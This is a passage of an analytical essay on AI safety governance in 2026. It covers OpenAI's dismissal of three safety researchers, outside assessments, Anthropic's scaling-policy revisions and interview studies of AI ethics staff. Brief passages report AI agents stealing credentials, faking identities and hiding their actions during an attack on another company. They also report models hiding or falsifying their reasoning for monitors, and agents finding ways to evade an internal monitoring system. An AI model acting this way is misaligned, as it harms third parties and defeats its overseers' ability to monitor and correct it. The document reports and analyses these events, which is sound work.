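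OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

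### What is agreed and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, that two of them dealt with outside safety organizations as part of their jobs, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The two sides also say they want the same things. The letter's requests were for OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed.

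OpenAI and the three disagree about whether the three broke any rules and how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The three wrote that nobody had run an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack before, and that the company was making up its policies as it went along. They say they stayed within the working norms of the time. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers can set aside a clear written rule on confidential information during a crisis, and an employee who follows the working norm might then still break the rule.

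The remaining dispute is about motive. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. In September each of the three had publicly called for slower development or drawn attention to safety problems. It is also a little odd that OpenAI found such different offences in three people who had worked closely together, and gave at least one of them nothing in writing.

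But OpenAI had an ordinary reason to be strict about information that autumn. Someone had just leaked details of its newest model's design, and Bloomberg's source said that some of what the three had allegedly shared was also about design. Publicly supporting slower development can't have been enough to get someone fired, because hundreds of OpenAI employees had done so in July. Contact with outsiders better explains the dismissals, at least for Korbak and Balesni, and it was also the issue in Aschenbrenner's case. It doesn't explain Wang's dismissal, unless the email was an excuse or OpenAI knows something it hasn't disclosed.

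No outsider has reviewed the evidence, so the question of motive has to stay open. The three have an interest in looking blameless. OpenAI benefits from being vague, though it may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees.

Neither side's account describes people who lost their jobs for refusing to lower a safety standard. OpenAI says they broke confidentiality. They say they worked through their managers and with the support of executives. If so, they behaved much like Nanda's trusted advisers, and it didn't protect them. Their letter does make one strict recommendation, that no leading company should go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor as long as the industry relies on monitoring for safety. But they published it after OpenAI had fired them, and no one has said how firmly they pressed it while they worked there.

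The dismissals may affect other employees whichever version is true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. A researcher who isn't sure whether they can send a message to METR will probably not send it. OpenAI could reduce that fear by privately explaining the dismissals to its safety staff, but the explanation would have to be specific, and the three say they didn't get one themselves.

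### Decisions that went the other way

OpenAI held back two models in two months in 2026, which it should have been less willing to do if its safety staff had simply lost their influence. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. In the last days of September it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its own safety tests, according to Constantin. News of the three dismissals broke the same week.

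The August decision followed from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires safeguards for a model with "critical" capabilities during development as well as before release. So whoever ran the tests could point to a commitment the leadership had already made, as Google's staff could when Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the company's early warning. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The decision came days after the reported end of the Preparedness team, whose job had been to spot when a model reached such a threshold, and the people who had done that job were still at the company.

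Safety ideas were also popular among the staff. According to the three, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July, which would make them about a third of all signatories. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. The heads of rival companies adopted the term, but she still lost her job.

Outside pressure is the obvious alternative explanation for OpenAI's caution. Its agents had attacked another company, House Democrats had written to demand answers, a British regulator was watching, and the Federal Trade Commission was questioning AI companies about the safety of their products. Leaders under that pressure might hold back a model even if they had stopped listening to their safety staff. But if the staff had not run the tests and reported a bad result, the leaders would not have known which model to hold back.

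The link between advice and change is clearer in METR's work. One of its researchers and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR reported on October 22, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that they had found several ways for an agent to evade the system. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, when they began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The report appeared three weeks after the dismissals, so they had not ended OpenAI's work with METR, which the three had feared might happen.

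### What became of the access promise

On September 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including one that gave the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

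OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organizations whose staff would work inside the company. The terms give them much more access than outside evaluators usually get, though still much less than employees have.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's own tests detect deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read the models' full chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for further access. It may also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal models. Transluce wrote that its access was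 "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them and assess whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, although he welcomed the pilot and thought all four participants were good choices.

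The rules on talking to employees are especially relevant to the October dismissals. Apollo's staff may talk to employees on a list that OpenAI approves. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to them and none could read the company's internal messages.

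The three had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. It has now done so for Apollo's pilot, but the rules are restrictive. An employee who notices a problem in a training run but isn't on the list can no longer mention it informally to an assessor. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for assessments of this kind, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

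As of early December 2026, OpenAI has kept part of the promise. Its announcement presented the pilot as meeting commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. Nobody defined "employee-like access" when OpenAI promised it, so the company could later decide what it meant. The promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" had the same weakness.

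The assessors obtained some protections that OpenAI's own safety staff lack. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Korbak knew far more about OpenAI than an outside assessor will learn in six weeks, but he had no agreement that let him tell the public when the company refused his requests.

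### One safety team or many

OpenAI defends the Preparedness change much as Microsoft and Meta defended theirs, and the argument has real merit. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments aren't the ones building the model. The Next Web pointed out that many organizations have moved their security specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered the move an improvement.

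As OpenAI describes it, the arrangement also avoids one weakness of Meta's. OpenAI's leaders for each risk report to the head of safety rather than to a product manager, so a cyber specialist who objects to a launch has a superior whose job is to take the objection seriously. How much this helps depends on who is above the head of safety. Since July the safety organization has been part of research, which mainly works on making models more capable. If the head of safety and the head of research disagree, Altman or someone he designates decides under the framework.

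Dividing the work by subject creates a different difficulty, because a single accident can involve several subjects. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents stole credentials, which is a cyber problem. They also coordinated with each other, faked identities and hid what they had done, and none of that belongs clearly to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. Each specialist could correctly report that the danger in their own area was tolerable, even if the combined danger was not. Somebody has to put the reports together, and under the old structure this was the job of a person with a title and a team.

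The August slowdown is encouraging, but it was an easy case for the new structure. The danger was confined to one subject, the threshold was already in writing, and the staff were probably still using methods that the Preparedness team had developed. Tests go out of date as models improve. The structure will face a harder case when a model is dangerous in a way that existing tests don't cover, and a specialist has to persuade the company to wait without a written threshold to cite.

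## Anthropic's safety commitments and their revision

The people who wrote Anthropic's safety commitments also run the company. It has still revised its main safety policy several times since 2023, and in February 2026 it withdrew the policy's best-known promise. This suggests that safety standards can erode for reasons other than executives overruling a weak safety team.

### Leaving OpenAI to compete with it

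Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left in December 2020. His sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the same time, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said the group believed that language models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that size alone would not make them safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

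In Hirschman's terms, the founders chose exit, but they meant to keep influencing OpenAI as its competitor. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's safety framework seems to have had some effect of this kind. Anthropic published it in September 2023, OpenAI published its own three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

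Critics reply that the founders had helped start the race they wanted to make safer. Amodei had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Other founders had helped show that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave every developer a reason to build bigger ones. Anthropic then became another competitor. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company is better able to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic's example draws rivals into racing on both safety and capabilities, which is not worthwhile if even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Jacob Coxon was harsher when he resigned, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

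Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly if the group had stayed. But leaving gave its members the power to set a company's rules, a power none of the safety teams described so far had.

### What the 2023 policy required

The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as devastation caused directly by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs.

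A model moved up a level when it crossed a capability threshold. It reached ASL-3, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security strong enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing one, it had to have experts test the model thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe. The company would define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that the next level's rules would always be written in advance.

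In its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, the company called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to measuring a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, so the company could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic explained in a footnote that this was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". It adopted the policy expecting the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

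### What became of the pause commitment

The first major revision, in October 2024, kept the commitment but changed how Anthropic judged its compliance. Instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, staff now had to make a written case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic also admitted several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. According to the erosion argument, decline begins when a company misses a deadline and then extends it. But three days is a small lapse, and Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the change, that the short interval made teams test often rather than well.

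A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. The policy had explicitly excused ASL-3 security from stopping highly sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. It thus loosened the requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

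That ended with version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that before using AI that can greatly accelerate research, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it.

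| Version | What Anthropic must do if its safeguards fall short |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release, without regard to what rivals do |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same, with a written case replacing preset tests |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

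In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one year, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

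Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. And after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' servers in the summer of 2026, it would be hard to find strong evidence that all competitors had contained the risk. What remains of the written commitment therefore applies mostly to circumstances that don't exist. The April statement added no obligation, because it left Anthropic free to choose whether to pause.

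Version 3.0 did add other duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside organization must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

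### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. This extends the argument for accommodation from a safety team dealing with its colleagues to a company dealing with the rest of its industry.

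Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. That June, the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's other reason is that it wrote the original rules too early. In 2023 it had to set safeguards for systems that nobody had yet built, a task it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it. It now thinks that fixed lists of controls are "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to show. This is a good reason to change the lists, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped the duty to stop when it can't show that a model is safe. Anthropic could have kept that duty under the more flexible standard.

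Many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its word. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why others should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. If that view spreads, the Race to the Top can reverse, with rivals copying Anthropic's retreat.

Anthropic could always revise its scaling policy, and an employee who defended the rewrite pointed out that the company had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But one critic recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it couldn't change course later. Some of those employees had disputed that Anthropic ever promised not to advance the state of AI, and had said the scaling policy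 was the promise outsiders should hold it to.

Critics mainly object that a commitment was never a standard if a company drops it once it starts to constrain what the company does. Anthropic replies that its commitment had not yet done so. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went on, had "not yet arisen". But two weeks earlier, on February 10, it had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and Anthropic was already publishing similar reports. The next threshold up carried heavier security requirements. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to break it, but when it could already see that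 it might have to.

### Sharma's resignation

On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that he wrote "The world is in peril", not only from AI or biological weapons but from a series of connected crises. He thought humanity was nearing "a threshold where our wisdom must grow" along with its power (Business Today, 2026). He also mentioned pressures within the organization to "set aside what matters most" (TinyFish). He planned to return to Britain, study poetry and "become invisible".

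Version 3.0 came out 15 days later, but the published passages of Sharma's letter don't support reading it as a protest against the new version. In them he named no policy, model or decision, and he put AI among several dangers. He may well have had a particular concession in mind when he wrote about pressure, since he worked on safeguards. The letter is evidence that the head of a safety team felt such pressure at a company run by safety-minded people, but it isn't evidence of what he asked for or whether anyone refused him.

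Fortune (2026) reported that the letter got about a million views in two days. Coxon's much more specific accusations in September passed 100 million views within days, though by then the public had also heard about AI agents breaking into real computer systems.

### What the 2026 risk reports disclosed

Anthropic's second risk report of the year, published on August 14, raised its rating of the risk that its models might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributed the change to recent security incidents, including three models that had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The higher rating suggests that Anthropic let bad news change its assessment. However, the company chose both the labels and the rating, and "very low" would have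 been hard to defend after it had disclosed the attacks.

In a more embarrassing disclosure, Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from its own February report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Such filters are among the ASL-3 protections that the company promised in February to maintain or improve, so a written standard can fail without anyone deciding to lower it. The public learned of the gap through the new reports, which must describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in the previous one.

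The report also covered an unreleased system, Model 2, which staff used "heavily" for programming and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, because OpenAI, usually the less cautious of the two in public, was slowing its own next model that month.

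METR, which had an unredacted copy, reviewed the section on AI research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress with AI itself responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than double. METR calculated from the unredacted copy that the pace was 1.97 times normal, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

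On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. Deciding early is prudent, because measurements of past progress arrive too late to guide the research that produced it. But Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish, so outsiders couldn't check the judgment.

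This was the first real test of the new policy. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed a comparable threshold without the required safeguards. Now it must instead pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. The company had already met one of the related goals on October 6, nearly three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounties. All of this may reduce the risk, but none of it requires the company to wait until the work is done. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported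 that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

### Staff doubts and a voluntary delay

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources said that the newest models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use.

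Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared leaders would choose profits over safety. Mills didn't say how many of these people worked at Anthropic, so the article can't show how widespread the distrust is there. But it suggests that having safety-minded founders doesn't stop staff from doubting the leadership once the company has a lot to lose.

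Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned a delay in training a recent model. On November 30, Amodei explained that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident had prompted the delay.

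Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He still rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable".

Nine months after withdrawing the pause commitment, Anthropic had thus done on its own much of what the commitment would have required. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when rivals are only a few months apart, but OpenAI had recently held back two models of its own, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. The decision was also voluntary, so different leaders, or the same ones facing a faster competitor, could decide otherwise without breaking any rule.

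### Telling a correction from erosion

A company that revises a safety standard may be correcting a rule it has learned doesn't serve its purpose, or eroding one that works as intended but has become too burdensome. Executives will usually describe either change as learning from experience, so to tell which it is, outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's explanation.

One way to judge a change to a safety commitment is to ask whether the reason for it is new. Anthropic learned in the first year of its policy that preset tests went out of date and that a three-month schedule led to rushed tests, and nobody could have been sure of either in 2023. Competition was not a new reason. Anthropic had foreseen that a rival's dangerous model might tempt it to lower its own requirements, and had included a footnote against doing so in the original policy. It may have underestimated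 the pressure or hoped for regulation that never came, but it was still giving way to the pressure that the rule was meant to withstand.

If Anthropic were only correcting honest mistakes in its early policy, some changes should have made it stricter, and some did. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But most of the 2026 additions concern reporting and oversight, whereas the biggest loosening removed the rule most likely to stop the company from training a model.

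Outsiders can also ask whether the new rule could ever force the company to act against its wishes, and who would decide whether it applied. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. METR can publish its disagreement, which is valuable, but it can't delay anything. A company that was only correcting its rules would have little reason not to give someone outside its management the power to delay, at least in the most dangerous cases.

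By these signs, most of the changes to testing look like corrections, while the loss of the pause commitment looks more like erosion. That loss doesn't closely resemble the normalization of deviance, because Anthropic announced the change, argued for it and published the old text beside the new. This openness lets critics measure how far Anthropic has retreated, and may make further retreats harder.

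The remaining evidence is Anthropic's conduct, and the delay counts in its favour. How the delay ends will be more telling. Amodei has said that the company will postpone training further if necessary. If Anthropic publishes the level of security and alignment it was waiting for, and an outside reviewer confirms before training starts that it has reached that level, it will have preserved most of what the 2023 commitment was meant to achieve. If training starts in January without those steps, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had decided it could wait no longer.

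## What AI ethics staff say about gaining and losing influence

Most of the people described so far became known because they lost a job, left publicly or ran a company. Researchers have also interviewed ethics staff, usually promising them anonymity, about ordinary launches that never reached the press. These interviews show how teams gain or lose influence long before anyone resigns or a company shuts them down.

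Four studies are especially useful. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) described the people whom Silicon Valley companies had begun to put in charge of ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined what helped or hindered such work. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote it, later ran Twitter's ethics team. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Ahlawat and colleagues looked most closely at how ethics staff deal with product teams.

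| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers chose them | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Had an ethics role, or had made ethics a personal mission, at companies with over 1,000 employees and large offices in California | Published in 2019 | Outside pressure creates the jobs, but company priorities shape the work |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organizations | Contacts and their referrals | Late 2019 | Most companies act only when outsiders push them |
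| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Approached more than 150 people from a list, referrals and LinkedIn suggestions | Around 2022 | Staff must persuade product teams and bear the risk themselves |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, at eight companies | LinkedIn searches, personal networks, online groups and referrals | February to July 2023 | Ethics work changes products mainly when it also serves the business |

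None of these samples is representative. Only about one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview, and many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The staff with the worst disputes may therefore be missing, although unhappy people may also have been keener to talk. The interviewees were also judging their own influence, and someone who believes their tact led to a change usually can't know whether the product manager would have made it anyway. So the studies are better evidence of what ethics staff do and how colleagues react than of how often their efforts succeed.

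### Late advice and launch dates

Product managers decide what ships, and they also control the time and money that an ethical fix needs. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had to persuade a product team to pay for new data or a fairness test out of its own project budget. Sam (a pseudonym, like all the names in the study) had worked at a large technology company, where teams said they had to get to launch but weren't hostile. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

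Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, which left everyone rushing to meet the deadline. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at another large company, thought most of the anger this caused would disappear if product teams consulted the ethics staff much earlier. If he is right, an ethics team may seem inflexible partly because colleagues hear about its standards late. Asking for more varied training data is a modest request while a team is still planning, but it may cause a long delay once the model is trained.

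Involving ethics staff late also favours superficial fixes. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees expected product teams to choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten if they responded to bad publicity without the ethics staff. Another described a company-wide blocklist, added before public demonstrations of new products, that broke other systems. In a negotiation over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused because it considered the feature an exciting selling point, but it agreed to a compromise of more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

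Ethics staff respond by trying to cause less friction. Some automate their tests so that engineers can run them with little effort. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that he found out who was influential on a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to message them too often. Building these relationships takes time away from finding and fixing problems, and frequent reorganizations can undo the work. An intern named James, for example, had three managers in three months.

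The studies include few of the people ethics teams negotiate with. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics or responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances can't represent an industry, but their answers suggest that a team may lack influence because colleagues don't know it exists, rather than because they resent its strictness.

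### Recasting ethics as product quality

Kate, a doctoral student who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, seldom used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She learned their jargon and offered to help them make a better product, a goal she found everyone could support. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees took the same approach. Some wanted to avoid an argument about values, while others believed that ethical products were better. A chatbot that invents facts, for example, is both irresponsible and hard to sell.

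An engineer who worked on the reliability of information at a social media company got more cooperation from product teams during elections and public unrest, when the company had more to fear from bad publicity. During these periods, the engineer developed a way to tell different kinds of sensitive content apart, which led to a broader project that continued afterwards. The company had a business reason to support the work because harmful content threatened its reputation as well as the public.

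The same engineer also wanted to promote better local content to help people participate in civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would do nothing for its main goals. Executives and product leaders wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make the platform more entertaining, and an integrity team had to point out that some of it was valuable to society. If product quality means keeping users entertained, this reduction would be an improvement. The argument that had helped the engineer limit embarrassing content therefore could not protect content whose loss might harm public life without hurting the product.

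Recasting can also leave ethics staff with an impossible burden of proof. James's employer made money from users' attention, and his team studied whether slowing down some of its AI products would make them more responsible. To persuade the company, the team had to show that it would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the products down. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when fairness work clearly makes a product perform worse and there is no legal threat, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

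A team can make a business case for a safeguard without weakening its request. The tactic becomes accommodation when staff stop raising problems that have no business case. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff narrowed their requests to what they expected product teams to accept, as Facebook's researchers had. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports that practitioners in many of the studies thought arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

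### Pressure from outside the company

Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees used outside pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. A polite adviser who offers a way to avoid a scandal can therefore benefit from harsh critics, because they make the scandal believable.

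Regulation works even better, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. One interviewee said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement. But legal arguments also narrow the work. Another interviewee had studied how to explain AI systems to their users until the team moved to legal compliance. That person thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but not for the users.

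### How a compulsory review helps

The better-established ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had become part of the release process. Some had begun with an optional review, "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The ethics staff learned which procedures worked while product teams got used to the questions, and the review eventually became compulsory with leaders' support. Product teams then had to document their products' risks and test results for reviewers at several stages. Reviewers required the most important changes before launch and allowed more time for those that would take longer. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question figures that looked cherry-picked.

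A compulsory review helps an ethics team even if the team can't block a launch. The team hears about products it might otherwise miss, since companies have sometimes kept release dates secret from ethics staff. Product teams also think about likely objections earlier because they know someone will raise them. Product teams that skip the review break a company rule, as they did at Microsoft if they hid a sensitive use.

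The history of these reviews is one of the better arguments for accommodation. Ethics staff at first accepted that product teams could refuse to take part, and meanwhile built support for a rule that depended less on goodwill. An ethics team that uses up its goodwill to change one feature has to earn it again before the next launch. But the staff still needed leaders to make the review compulsory, and uninterested leaders could have left it optional indefinitely.

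The scientist who joined a launch three months before release found that a review can also become a formality. Ahlawat and colleagues suggested that teams measuring bias count how often the company approves an update that exceeds the agreed limit. A high count would mean that the review changed little.

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine-learning conference, several groups wanted much more than a compulsory review. They recommended that people at many levels, from employees to board members, be able to stop an AI project, and that nobody be able to overrule them. The participants already had a strong interest in responsible AI and were designing rules for an imaginary company, so their proposal shows what some advocates would like but is poor evidence that a real company would accept it.

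### The personal cost of pressing

Where no process requires staff to object, individuals have to decide to do so themselves. Sam told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud" about slowing down. Companies tended to judge employees by their contribution to targets such as revenue or user numbers, so someone who delayed a product over an ethical problem could miss out on a promotion. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work after realizing that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought companies failed to recognize the pressure on ethics staff who had to tell a team to cancel its launch, often without the seniority to make that decision.

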